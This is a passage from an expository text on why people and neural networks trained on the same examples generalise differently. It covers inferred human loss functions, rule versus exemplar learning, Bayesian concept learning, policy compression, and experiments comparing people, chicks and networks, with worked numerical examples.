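The experiments with nine objectives include both kinds of case. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer and relearned the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the networks with high class separation did much better than those trained with ordinary softmax. Pets were a partial exception to the poor transfer results. Label smoothing beat ordinary softmax on them by 92.9% to 92.0%, and 25 of the 37 breeds were already ImageNet classes. Telling car models apart, by contrast, requires distinctions within ImageNet classes, and class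 separation shrinks those differences.

A designer can therefore choose what to discard if the future task is known, but otherwise has a reason to keep more than the current task needs. Starting with a coarse representation and adding detail later can help. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) showed in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck* that this does as well as building the detailed representation directly whenever the input determines the label exactly. In small numerical examples of other problems, it usually did only slightly worse.

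Their result assumes that the label stays the same and that the learner can go back to the original inputs for missing detail. A learner that stored only the colour of each object cannot work out later which objects were balls.

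## Why people taught the same examples answer new cases differently

Psychologists can't observe a person's loss function, prior or representation directly, so they infer them, usually from tasks in which people who differ in one of these would give different answers. Their experiments suggest that most of the causes of disagreement between neural networks also affect people, though the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

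### Working out a loss function from where people aim

Suppose a player slides a disc towards a target on an uneven table. The disc stops 1 cm to the left of where she aims 80% of the time, and 4 cm to the right 20% of the time. These errors average zero. If her loss from an error $e$ is $|e|^\alpha$ and she shifts her aim $m$ cm to the right, her average loss is

$$0.8\,|m-1|^\alpha+0.2\,|m+4|^\alpha .$$

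Under squared loss ($\alpha=2$), she should not shift her aim. With a smaller exponent, the rare 4 cm miss matters less, so she should aim further right to bring the common landing spot closer to the target.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Loss from a 4 cm error, relative to 1 cm | Best shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0 cm |
| 1.7 | 10.6 | 0.39 cm |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.71 cm |
| 1 | 4 | 1 cm |

A researcher can run this calculation backwards by observing where someone aims and finding the loss function that makes that aim best. In 2004, Körding and Wolpert did this by controlling how skewed people's errors were in a movement task and measuring how people adjusted. The inferred loss grew roughly as the square of the error for small errors, but more slowly than the square for large ones.

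Two simple curves describe this result. One is a power function with an exponent of about 1.7. The other is an upside-down bell curve,

$$\text{loss}(e)=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is almost quadratic near zero and then levels off. If $\sigma$ is 2 cm, doubling a 1 cm error makes the loss 3.3 times as large, while doubling a 6 cm error raises it by only 1%.

The curves differ most for large errors, so *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015) compared them on a task where such errors are common. In it, 24 people followed a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. This control is imprecise, and typical errors were about 1 cm, compared with 0.025 cm in the earlier experiment. The power function's best exponent was 1.69, about the same as before. The bell curve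 fitted the new data equally well, but its width $\sigma$ had to rise from about 2 cm to 17 cm, so only the power function carried over from one task to the other.

The middle half of the participants had exponents between 1.53 and 1.78. In the disc game, people at the two ends of that range should shift their aim by 0.66 cm and 0.28 cm. They would aim at different places even if they had seen the same errors and learned the same odds from them.

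### Feedback can change the loss

The exponent also depends on the task. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) had 90 people reach for a target 500 times without seeing their arm. On each reach, a computer shifted the cursor sideways by a random amount from a skewed distribution. Aiming 5.4 mm to one side would minimise squared error, while aiming 10.7 mm to the same side would hit the target most often.

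A third of the participants saw where the cursor ended up, and they aimed close to the first position. Another third learned only whether they had hit the target, with a pleasant sound and two Canadian cents for each hit. They aimed further out (the confidence interval for their average was 7.1 to 10.8 mm). The rest received both kinds of feedback and aimed like the first group, even though this meant fewer hits and less money.

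The first two groups experienced the same distribution of shifts but learned to aim differently. Different loss functions may not be the only reason, because people told only "hit" or "miss" also get less information about the shifts. In a separate experiment with 30 people, Cashaback and colleagues estimated an average loss-function exponent of 1.99, almost exactly squared error. They suggest that people become less sensitive to large errors when the errors cover a wider range than the 3 cm in their study.

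Changing how feedback scores an error can also change the loss function that people seem to use. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* reports this for judgements of short time intervals. A skewed loss function explained people's answers well when the feedback measured error with the same skew. Among six people who received feedback based on ordinary error, squared error best explained the answers of four, and the skewed loss was not the best explanation for any of them.

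In everyday life, people often get no such feedback and have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. In the preprint *What Loss Functions Do Humans Optimize When They Perform Regression and Classification*, Ryu and Srinivasan (2023) asked 23 people to place a horizontal line that "best describes" a set of dots. With 20 dots, an exponent of 1.7 on the error fitted their choices best on average. With 400 or 8,000 dots the exponent was lower, so people gave outlying dots less weight. But people differed widely, and each person's choices also varied a lot from trial to trial.

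### Straight lines and remembered answers

People who have learned all their examples perfectly can still make different predictions about new cases, so loss functions cannot explain every disagreement. Psychologists study this with function learning, in which people learn to predict one quantity from another, such as how much they will enjoy a dish from how spicy it is.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel published a widely used version of this experiment in 1997. They trained people on the middle part of a straight-line, exponential or quadratic relation, then asked about inputs outside that range. People gave answers beyond any they had seen in training, which someone who only repeats stored answers could not do. But on the curved relations, their answers strayed from the true curve towards a straight line. The researchers explained this with a model that stores individual examples and, when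 given an unfamiliar input, extends the line through neighbouring examples.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In 2014 McDaniel and colleagues trained people on a V-shaped relation and looked at each person's answers outside the training range. Suppose the rule is $y=2|x-100|$ and training covers inputs from 80 to 120. Two people can answer every training example perfectly and still differ on an input of 150. Someone who has worked out the rule answers 100, while someone who has memorised the examples might give the answer for the closest one, which is 40.

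McDaniel and colleagues found people of both kinds, whom they called rule learners and exemplar learners. People with greater working memory capacity tended to be rule learners. In later category-learning tasks, exemplar learners were more likely to classify a new item by its superficial resemblance to an old one, while rule learners were better at applying an abstract category to new material. How a person extended a curve therefore partly predicted how they would classify objects. The dax and fep test measures the same contrast in networks, but these people differed despite having had the same training. The evidence comes from a few laboratory tasks, and dividing people into two types may exaggerate a difference of degree.

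### Why did someone choose these examples?

According to *Unifying principles of generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024), psychologists argued for decades about whether people generalise by rules or by similarity, and most now favour models that combine the two. One such model, Bayesian concept learning, gives a probability to every rule that fits the examples. Someone who averages over many rules generalises smoothly, much like someone who judges by similarity.

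The model also takes account of how the examples were selected. If a teacher picks $n$ examples at random from the members of a category, a possible category $h$ with $|h|$ members has probability

$$p(h\mid \text{examples})\;\propto\;\frac{p(h)}{|h|^{\,n}}$$

as long as it contains all the examples, and zero otherwise. Small categories gain because the examples would be a bigger coincidence if the category were large.

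Suppose a village has 100 dogs, 10 of them terriers, and two visitors hear a villager call three different terriers "zorps". Before hearing this, both visitors thought the word was equally likely to mean "terrier" or "dog". The first assumes that the villager picked the three as examples of zorps. This makes "terrier" $10^3=1{,}000$ times as probable as "dog", so she gives a passing poodle a 0.1% chance of being a zorp. The second assumes that the villager was just naming whichever dogs walked past. What he heard is then equally likely under both meanings, so he gives the poodle a 50% chance. Their predictions differ only because they make different assumptions about how the examples were chosen.

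### Passing a pattern along a chain

Iterated learning is a way to find out what people expect before they see any examples. The first person learns from some examples, then answers test questions. Those answers become the training examples for the second person, whose answers train the third, and so on. Each person's expectations distort the pattern a little, and the distortions accumulate.

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky ran chains of learners in which each person learned a function from the previous person's answers. Some chains began with a rising straight line, and others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of numbers. Within nine learners, most chains produced a rising straight line. Griffiths and colleagues reported in 2008 that chains which passed on categories of simple objects also drifted towards the kinds of category that people find easy to learn.

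In theory, if every learner is Bayesian with the same prior and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain ends up visiting each hypothesis as often as the prior says. Suppose there are two possible rules, A with prior probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. Each learner receives a single example, which points to the previous learner's rule 90% of the time and to the other rule 10% of the time. A learner whose example points to A adopts A with probability $0.72/0.74=0.97$. If the example points to B, the learner still adopts A with probability $0.08/0.26=0.31$. When a chain starts from rule B, the chance that a later learner holds rule A is:

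| Learner | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds rule A | 37% | 57% | 77% | 80% |

The starting rule has almost no effect by the ninth learner, and the 80% that remains is the prior. But this result depends on how people choose. If each learner adopted the more probable rule, everyone in this chain would follow the example they received, and A and B would each come up half the time. So a chain that converges on straight lines shows that people lean towards them, but not exactly how strongly.

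Chains also reveal what people have in common rather than how they differ. If one person in the chain expects a falling line, the next few learners will probably undo that person's influence.

### Stretching the features that matter

Two people with similar expectations can still disagree if they attend to different features. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the chance of extending a response from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", where things that people easily confuse lie close together. Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model added selective attention to this idea. The distance between a new item $x$ and a stored example $i$ is

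$$d(x,i)=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-i_k| ,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1,$$

where $w_k$ is the attention paid to feature $k$. (This is the version for features that people can easily separate, such as size and colour.) Paying more attention to a feature stretches the space along it, so items that differ in that feature move apart. The space shrinks along the features that lose attention. The probability of putting the item in category A is then

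$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,i)}}{\sum_{\text{all }i}e^{-c\,d(x,i)}},$$

where $c$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Suppose two walkers learn that a large dark mushroom is poisonous and a small pale one is safe, and then find a large pale one. A difference in size or colour counts as 1, and $c=5$.

| Walker | Attention to size | Attention to colour | Distance to the poisonous one | Distance to the safe one | Chance of answering "poisonous" |
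|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% |

Attention in this model can change with the task. In 1986 Nosofsky had two people sort the same 16 figures into categories in several ways. He could predict their answers from how often they confused the figures, but only if he let the attention weights differ between sets of categories.

Mack, Preston and Love looked for a similar change in the brain in 2020. People in a scanner learned to sort insects that varied in three features. The insects stayed the same, but the rule depended on one feature in the simplest problem, a combination of two in the next and all three in the hardest. The researchers measured activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, and treated it as more compressed when they needed fewer independent patterns to describe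 it. As people learned, the activity became more compressed for simple rules than for complex ones. People with more compressed activity also attended more selectively to the relevant features, judging by a model fitted to their answers.

The insects were the same throughout, so their appearance cannot explain the difference. But counting patterns of brain activity, like measuring effective rank in a network, can miss a feature that contributes only weakly to the activity. The link with attention is a correlation, so it does not show that compression in this region caused people to generalise as they did.

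### Trading reward for simplicity

Fang and Sims tested in 2025 whether a pressure towards simple representations helps to explain how people generalise. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises reward. They added a cost for the information that a representation $Z$ keeps about the situation $S$:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb E[\text{reward}]-\lambda\, I(S;Z).$$

This objective is the information bottleneck's trade-off with reward in place of a label. A learner with this objective gives two situations the same code if they call for the same actions, so it applies whatever it later learns about one to the other. For example, someone who has always had to treat two customers alike might assume that a new rule for one also holds for the other. In two experiments, models with the added penalty generalised about as well as people did, while conventional reinforcement learning models generalised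 less well.

A related approach, policy compression, puts the limit on what people do instead of on what they represent. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, define its complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions:

$$I_\pi(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)} ,$$

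where $P(a)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ overall. If the person can use only a limited number of bits, the policy that earns the most reward is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;P^*(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the action in that situation, $P^*(a)$ is the overall frequency of the action under this best policy, and $\beta$ rises with the number of bits available. The factor $P^*(a)$ makes the person more likely to choose habitual actions, while the factor containing $Q(s,a)$ makes them more likely to choose the best action for the situation.

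Suppose the left road is faster on 80% of mornings and the right road on the other 20%, and the radio always reports which one is faster. Taking the faster road is worth 1, and taking the slower road is worth 0.

| Bits of the report used | Takes the left road when it is faster | Takes the right road when it is faster | Fast journeys overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 56% | 90% |
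| 0.72 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A driver who uses about a third of the information gets half of the possible improvement. With any capacity above zero bits, a driver does best by using the report at least a little. Ignoring it is best only when the weight on reward, $\beta$, is too low to make even a fraction of a bit worthwhile (here, below $\log 4$). Two drivers who know the same facts and want the same thing can therefore disagree on mornings when the right road is faster, because one puts less effort into the decision.

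The complexity of a person's policy is only a lower limit on how much information their representation keeps. A driver might remember the report perfectly and still turn left out of habit, so low policy complexity does not prove that a person has compressed the input.

People also tend to think of only a few options, usually ones that are good in most situations. Two people who consider different options can choose differently even if they would agree on the value of every option. Liu and Gershman combined this limit with policy compression. In an experiment where the best option depended on the situation, people adjusted both the number of options they considered and the complexity of their policies to suit the task. Their results were close to the best these limits allow.

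Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, apply description length to habits. Their model has a default policy $\pi_0$, which has to be simple, and a control policy $\pi$, which can depart from it at a cost:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb E[\text{reward}]-\lambda\big[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\big].$$

$L(\pi_0)$ is the description length of the default, and $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy differs from it.

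The researchers simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and must either read the word or name the ink. Because reading came up more often in training, the default policy learned to read the word whatever the instruction was, and the control policy had to override it to name the ink. In a navigation task, the researchers removed the control policy after training. The model then always went to the destination it had visited most often, even when told to go elsewhere, much as some patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex do. These matches are qualitative because the researchers compared patterns of behaviour and did not fit the model to individual people's answers.

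### Does the brain minimise any of this?

The main objection to all these models is that they describe what people do without showing that the brain calculates a loss or counts bits. Different combinations of beliefs and loss functions can also lead to the same behaviour. In the disc game, a player with an exponent of 1.7 who knows that the disc has a 20% chance of going far to the right should shift her aim by 0.39 cm. A player with squared loss who thinks the chance is only 12% should shift his by 0.40 cm. A researcher who assumes that both know the true odds would wrongly conclude that they have the same loss function.

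People do misjudge such odds. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* compared people's real pointing errors with the errors they seemed to expect when choosing between targets, and found large, systematic differences. Körding and Wolpert (2006), in *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control*, note that choices alone can never reveal a person's full utility function (the negative of a loss), since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, for instance, changes no decision. That ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but a mistaken belief about the odds can look like a different loss function and then lead to wrong predictions in a new task.

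A model can also be right about the average person and wrong about individuals. In Cashaback and colleagues' experiment, the best aim for hitting the target depended on how much a person's movements varied. The group that learned only about hits came close to the best aim on average, but how much a person's movements varied had practically no relation to where that person aimed ($R^2=0.003$). This is a serious problem for using such models to explain why two people differ.

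In 2012 Bowers and Davis made a broader version of the objection against Bayesian models in psychology, arguing that researchers have so much freedom in choosing the prior and the loss that they can fit almost any result after the fact. Griffiths and colleagues replied that these models describe the problem a person has to solve and what a good solution looks like, not how the brain reaches it. This is a reasonable defence of the models as descriptions, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people disagree because of a difference inside them in, say, the exponent.

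A better reply is to make predictions that the model could get wrong. Körding and Wolpert agree that a measured cost function is useful only if it predicts new movements. The exponent of about 1.7 did fairly well when Sensinger and colleagues moved to a different task with much larger errors. Policy compression predicts that the driver will always turn left as $\beta$ approaches zero, whereas a standard model of noisy choice predicts that the driver will pick a road at random. Liu and Gershman report that people's choices are pulled towards frequent actions, as policy compression predicts. But a simpler mechanism that just repeats common actions might produce the same pull, so this result does not show that the brain limits how many bits it uses.

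### Nobody starts from the same place

In most of these experiments, people received equivalent training, but each had already learned from years of other examples. A person is therefore more like a pretrained model whose earlier training data nobody recorded than like a neural network that starts from random weights, which a researcher can copy exactly.

A preference that seems built-in may therefore come from earlier learning. People may expect rising straight lines because many everyday quantities go up together, such as the size of a parcel and its weight. Schooling can also change which answer people consider best. Ryu and Srinivasan cite a 2020 study by Gillan in which people who had studied regression drew lines closer to the least-squares fit, while people who hadn't seemed to use other methods. Invented words and insects reduce the influence of past experience, but people still bring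 habits of attention to them.

To estimate how much of the disagreement between people is noise, researchers can give the same person the same problem twice and compare how often that person's two answers differ with how often two people's answers differ. If the two rates are about equal, the disagreement between people may be mostly noise, with no need to explain it by different priors or loss functions. The comparison is imperfect because researchers cannot return a person to the same starting point, as they can when they rerun a model with a new random seed. The person may remember the first answer and has had more practice by the second attempt.

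## People and neural networks given the same material

Studies often find that people and neural networks generalise differently. For example, people classify objects by shape, while many image networks use texture. To attribute the difference to the learners, researchers have to give both the same examples, in comparable amounts. They also have to give both the same feedback, since a learner that is given the right answer after every trial gets more information than one that is given a score after every hundred. Finally, they have to account for what each had learned beforehand.

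The third condition is the hardest to meet because an adult in a laboratory has decades of experience, and a network may have trained on a million photographs before the experiment begins. Researchers can use materials that are new to both, give the network some of the experience that people have, or study newborn animals.

### A dot or a line?

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, used new materials to compare preferences for simplicity. On each trial, a person saw two shapes, such as a dot and a line, and ten scattered red points. The experimenters described the shapes as flower beds and the points as seeds from one flower. The flower could be anywhere in either bed, and people had to decide which bed it was in.

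A line is the more flexible explanation, because a flower on a line can stand in many places. A Bayesian learner allows for this by averaging over all the places. For a shape $M$ and points $X$, it computes

$$p(X\mid M)=\int w(\theta)\,p(X\mid M,\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is a position on the shape and $w(\theta)$ is its prior probability. Most positions on a long line are far from the points and lower the average.

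Suppose the dot and a line of length 1 are one unit apart, the seeds scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and the centre of the ten seeds lies halfway between the shapes, opposite the middle of the line. The dot and the nearest point on the line explain the seeds equally well. But the probability of the seeds averaged over the whole line is only 0.70 times their probability under the dot, so the dot is the better answer, with a probability of 59%.

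With enough data, the logarithm of this average is approximately the fit of the best position minus four penalties:

$$\log p(X\mid M)\approx \log p(X\mid M,\hat\theta)-\Big[\tfrac d2\log\tfrac{N}{2\pi}+B+\log V+R\Big].$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the best position and $N$ is the number of points. The penalties are:

- **Dimensionality**, which depends on the number of free parameters $d$. A dot has none and a line has one.
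- **Boundary**, $B$, which applies when the best position is at the end of a shape. If two lines come equally close to the seeds but one lies across from them and the other points away, the second has fewer positions nearby.
- **Volume**, $V$, which here is the length of the line. If one line is three times as long as another, each stretch of it is a third as likely to hold the flower.
- **Robustness**, $R$, which depends on curvature. A curve that bends around the seeds has many positions almost as good as the best one, while a curve that bends away has few.

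Piasini and colleagues derived the boundary penalty and took the other three from earlier theory. They tested 202 people in four groups, each with a pair of shapes designed to bring out one penalty. Each person did 500 trials and saw a score only after every 100. An ideal learner that used the penalties would get only about five more trials right than one that always picked the nearest shape, so people had little chance to discover the advantage during the experiment.

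The researchers then estimated people's sensitivity to each penalty, or how strongly it affected their choices relative to distance from the seeds. A sensitivity of 0 means that people ignored the penalty, and 1 means that they gave it the best possible weight. The average sensitivities were 4.66 for dimensionality, 1.12 for boundary, 0.23 for volume and 2.21 for robustness.

In the example, the dimensionality penalty on the line is 0.23. Leaving aside the effect of the line's ends, an ideal learner would switch from the dot to the line when the centre of the seeds was 52% of the way across. Someone with a sensitivity of 4.66 to this penalty would wait until it was 61% of the way across. People also favoured shorter lines much less than they should have. When two lines fit equally well and one is three times as long, the shorter one should be favoured by a factor of three, but a sensitivity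 to length of 0.23 reduces that factor to 1.3.

These are averages, and the differences between people were large compared with the uncertainty in each person's estimate. People whose sensitivity was further from 1 tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.69 for dimensionality but only −0.10 for volume. Two people who saw the same seeds could therefore choose different beds because they weighted simplicity differently.

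### When simplicity gives the wrong answer

In a second experiment, 201 new people saw the same kinds of display but had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the points. For this task, the best sensitivity to every penalty was 0, because preferring the simpler shape could only cause mistakes.

| Penalty | People asked for the source (best value 1) | People asked for the nearest shape (best value 0) |
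|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

The preference for fewer dimensions was about half as strong, but the other preferences hardly changed. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people were unsure exactly which position on each shape was closest, so they considered many positions at once. Blurry vision or careless answers would not produce the same pattern. In the researchers' simulations, noise in perceiving the points pushed choices towards the more complex shape, and noise in choosing favoured neither shape.

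They also trained 50 networks on each version of the task. Networks trained to find the source developed preferences close to the ideal ones and differed from each other much less than people did. Networks trained to find the nearest shape had sensitivities close to 0 for all four penalties. So the networks used simplicity only when it helped, while people used it in both cases.

However, the people and the networks did not learn from the same material. Each network trained on 250,000 trials and received the correct answer to every one, while each person had a brief tutorial and was then told their score five times over 500 trials. The networks' training shapes also varied in length or curvature, whereas each person saw a single pair of shapes. Part of each network had already learned to recognise photographs.

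The experiment shows that people's preference for simplicity persists when the instructions change, and that these networks can learn to predict without it. It does not show what people would do after 250,000 corrected trials, or what a network would do after 500 trials and five scores. Training a network under the latter conditions would test whether it also starts with a preference for simplicity, as the experiments on networks with random weights suggest.

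The three reviewers whose comments appear with *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* praised the work but had reservations. One doubted that sensitivity to these quantities means people prefer simpler shapes, and found it hard to see what boundary and robustness have to do with simplicity. Piasini and colleagues replied that people chose the simpler shape more often when both were equally far from the points. This answers the first doubt fairly well for the dot and the line. For the other pairs, "simpler" has the technical meaning that fewer positions fit the points well, which is not what most people mean by the word.

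The same reviewer pointed out that the experiment used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers agreed that a wider range would be useful, but noted that the boundary and robustness penalties also change with the position of the points, so the experiment covered many values of both.

Another reviewer doubted that people could compute such penalties during a trial and asked whether they use simple rules of thumb instead. Piasini and colleagues had suggested that people give more weight to penalties that are easier to compute, which would explain why they gave so little to volume. But they conceded in their reply that volume is easy to compute in this task, since it depends only on the length of a line, so it is still unclear why people nearly ignored length.

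### One task at a time, or both together

People and networks can also react in opposite ways to the order of the same examples. In 2018 Flesch and colleagues showed people pictures of trees that varied in how leafy and how branchy they were. In one garden, leafiness determined whether a tree would grow well, and in another, branchiness did. People learned both rules by trial and error. Some practised in one garden for a long time before moving to the other, while others switched between gardens at random. All then took a test that mixed the two gardens.

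People who had practised one garden at a time did better on the mixed test than people who had practised with the gardens mixed. Standard neural networks, however, learned both rules when the gardens were mixed, but when they trained on one garden and then the other, they forgot the first rule, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A very simple learner illustrates the problem. It predicts growth from $w_1\ell+w_2b$, where $\ell$ is 1 for a leafy tree and −1 for a bare one, and $b$ is 1 for a branchy tree and −1 for a sparse one. It uses the same weights in both gardens. Training on the first garden gives the weights (1, 0). Training on the second then changes them to (0, 1), and the learner loses the first rule. Mixing the two gardens in training gives (½, ½), which predicts correctly when a tree is both leafy and branchy, or neither, but outputs 0 for other trees and so makes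 no prediction about them.

| Learner | Accuracy in the first garden | Accuracy in the second garden |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, one garden after the other | 50% | 100% |
| Shared weights, gardens mixed | 75% | 75% |
| A separate rule for each garden | 100% | 100% |

(The middle row assumes that the learner guesses when its score is zero.) A network that receives the garden as part of its input can learn separate rules. But in ordinary training on one garden at a time, training on the second garden still changes weights used for the first.

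Flesch and colleagues used people's errors to infer how they represented the two tasks. Someone who blends the rules makes mistakes mainly on trees with many leaves but few branches, or many branches but few leaves. Someone with separate rules might misjudge how leafy a tree has to be, but ignores its branches in the leafiness garden. People who had practised one garden at a time made errors more like those of someone with separate rules.

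Before training, participants arranged the tree pictures by similarity, and those whose arrangements reflected leafiness and branchiness gained more from practising one garden at a time. Flesch and colleagues gave networks similar prior knowledge by first training them to encode and reconstruct the pictures, without rules or rewards, and the networks then forgot less. Part of the difference between people and networks therefore came from what they had learned before the first trial.

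In 2023 Flesch and other colleagues proposed two changes that make a network behave more like people. The first is a lagging signal for the current garden, which still partly reflects recent trials. If the garden keeps changing, the learner often applies feedback to the wrong rule, a problem that long blocks avoid. The second is a learning rule that ties each garden to its own hidden units, which protects what the network learned about the first garden while it learns the second. The model reproduces the human pattern, but other mechanisms might do so too.

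People, too, sometimes learn better from mixed practice than from practising one thing at a time. In 2008 Kornell and Bjork found that people learned to recognise painters' styles better when they saw works by different artists mixed together. Mixing puts contrasting examples next to each other, which probably helps when the categories are hard to tell apart. The garden task is hard for a different reason, because people have to keep two rules separate.

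### Chicks and networks in the same room

Newborn animals come closest to meeting the third condition. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks from hatching in chambers whose walls are screens, so the experimenters control nearly everything the chicks see. A chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees, which in these chambers is computer-generated. The experimenters later show that object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on another, and record where the chick spends its time.

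In 2013 Wood reported that chicks that had seen a single object from a limited range of angles could recognise it from new ones. His laboratory later built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, moved a simulated animal around it, and trained networks on the images the animal recorded. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers learned features that identified the object from new angles. Networks therefore do not always need millions of varied photographs to learn this skill, although critics had often assumed they did.

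The chicks and the networks were still tested differently. A chick shows that it recognises an object by walking towards it. The researchers tested the networks by training a simple classifier on the networks' features, using labels that the chicks never received. The classifier's success shows that the features contain the information needed to recognise an object, but not that the network would use it without this extra training.

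In 2024 Garimella and colleagues raised chicks in a chamber with one object on one background, then tested them with new backgrounds. They also placed artificial chicks, controlled by various learning algorithms, in a virtual copy of the chamber. All the real chicks recognised the object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial ones did. The artificial chicks had learned to respond to the object and background together.

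This is a version of the cue-conflict test. During rearing, the object and the background always appeared together, so a learner could not determine from the images alone which one mattered. The chicks and the algorithms made different predictions because they had different inductive biases.

The chicks may have hatched with their bias rather than learned it in the chamber. Newly hatched chicks with no visual experience already prefer head-like patterns and animal-like movements. Evolution shaped their brains over millions of generations, and no experiment can remove that history. A network also has built-in assumptions, but they come from its designers.

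Movement also makes it hard to give two learners identical data. A chick decides where to look, so its next image depends on what it has already learned, while a network trained on a recording gets images that someone else chose. In 1963 Held and Hein used pairs of kittens to show how much this can matter. One kitten in each pair walked around a patterned enclosure while a harness moved the other along the same path in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the active kittens developed normal visually guided movement. Artificial chicks that control their own movements remove part of this mismatch, though their bodies and motives are much simpler than those of real chicks.

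### Learning from a child's camera

Researchers can record part of what a child sees and hears and train a network on the recording. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child from 6 to 25 months of age, and on transcripts of the speech around him. The network learned to give similar encodings to images and speech that occurred together.

In one test, the network was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the child's recordings. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, reached about 67%. But when the pictures showed objects on a plain white background, the child-trained network's accuracy fell to about 35%. It had learned connections between words and objects, but many depended on the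 child's surroundings.

Later studies have tested how far this result extends. In 2025, Vong and Lake trained networks separately on automatically transcribed recordings from each of three children. All the networks learned to connect words with objects, but how they learned varied with the child, so different experience also leads to different learners. Ke and colleagues, also in 2025, examined the units inside the network from the 2024 study and found some that responded to objects whose names it had never learned. The network's answers to questions about words therefore didn't reflect all of its visual knowledge.

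Long and colleagues collected BabyView, a larger set of home videos, and found that networks improved as they trained on more of it. These networks still did worse than ones trained on curated collections, especially at visual tasks. But children learn well from this kind of experience, so either they learn differently from networks or the recordings leave out something important.

The recordings leave out a lot. Sixty-one hours is about 1% of the time a child of that age has been awake. A camera on the head does not record exactly where the eyes point, how a ball feels or what happens when the child decides to throw it. A parent also adjusts what she says to what the child is looking at or trying to do, whereas a network trained on the recording cannot influence what she says. If such a network succeeds, the skill can be learned from the recorded part alone, but a failure may be due to the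 missing experience, the learning method or something the child had at birth.

### How people and language models group words

Adults and language models are even harder to match, because there is no complete record of what either learned from, but researchers can still compare the results. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how people and more than 40 models, ranging from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters, organise everyday concepts. They used three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people had judged 1,049 items, rating, for instance, how good an example of a bird a robin is.

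The researchers clustered each model's encodings of the items with k-means, a method that keeps items close to the centre of their cluster. They compared the clusters with people's categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters and was trained to fill in hidden words, reached 0.60.

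These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers used the human categories to choose the best layer. They also report an average of about 0.45 for the models' input encodings, but no language model scores above 0.29 in their detailed results for that level.

Models agreed with people much less about which members of a category are typical than about which items belong to it. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's encoding was to that of the category's name, and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. Most models that predict the next word had correlations below 0.2. Correlations across the three experiments ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed encoding. If a model extends what it learns about robins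 to other birds by similarity, it can therefore group robins with penguins, as people do, and still generalise differently from people.

This test is indirect, though, because it compares people's answers about typicality with distances between a model's encodings, rather than with the model's own answers. If asked, a model might rate robins as more typical than penguins even if those distances do not reflect it.

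### Are human concepts inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\frac1{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2 ,$$

where $e_i$ is an item's encoding and $\bar e_c$ is the average encoding in its category. The first term is the number of bits that the category reveals about the item, and the second measures how spread out each category is. A lower total counts as a better compromise between compression and meaning. With $\beta=1$, the models' clusters scored lower than people's categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that models favour compression, while people keep less compact concepts that help them reason flexibly.

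The formula does not treat the two sides equally, however. It needs an encoding for every item, and the psychology experiments supply only categories and ratings. If the encodings come from a model, the model's clusters have a built-in advantage. Suppose a model places a robin at 0, a penguin at 3, a trout at 4 and a salmon at 5:

| Grouping | Bits | Spread | $\mathcal L$ |
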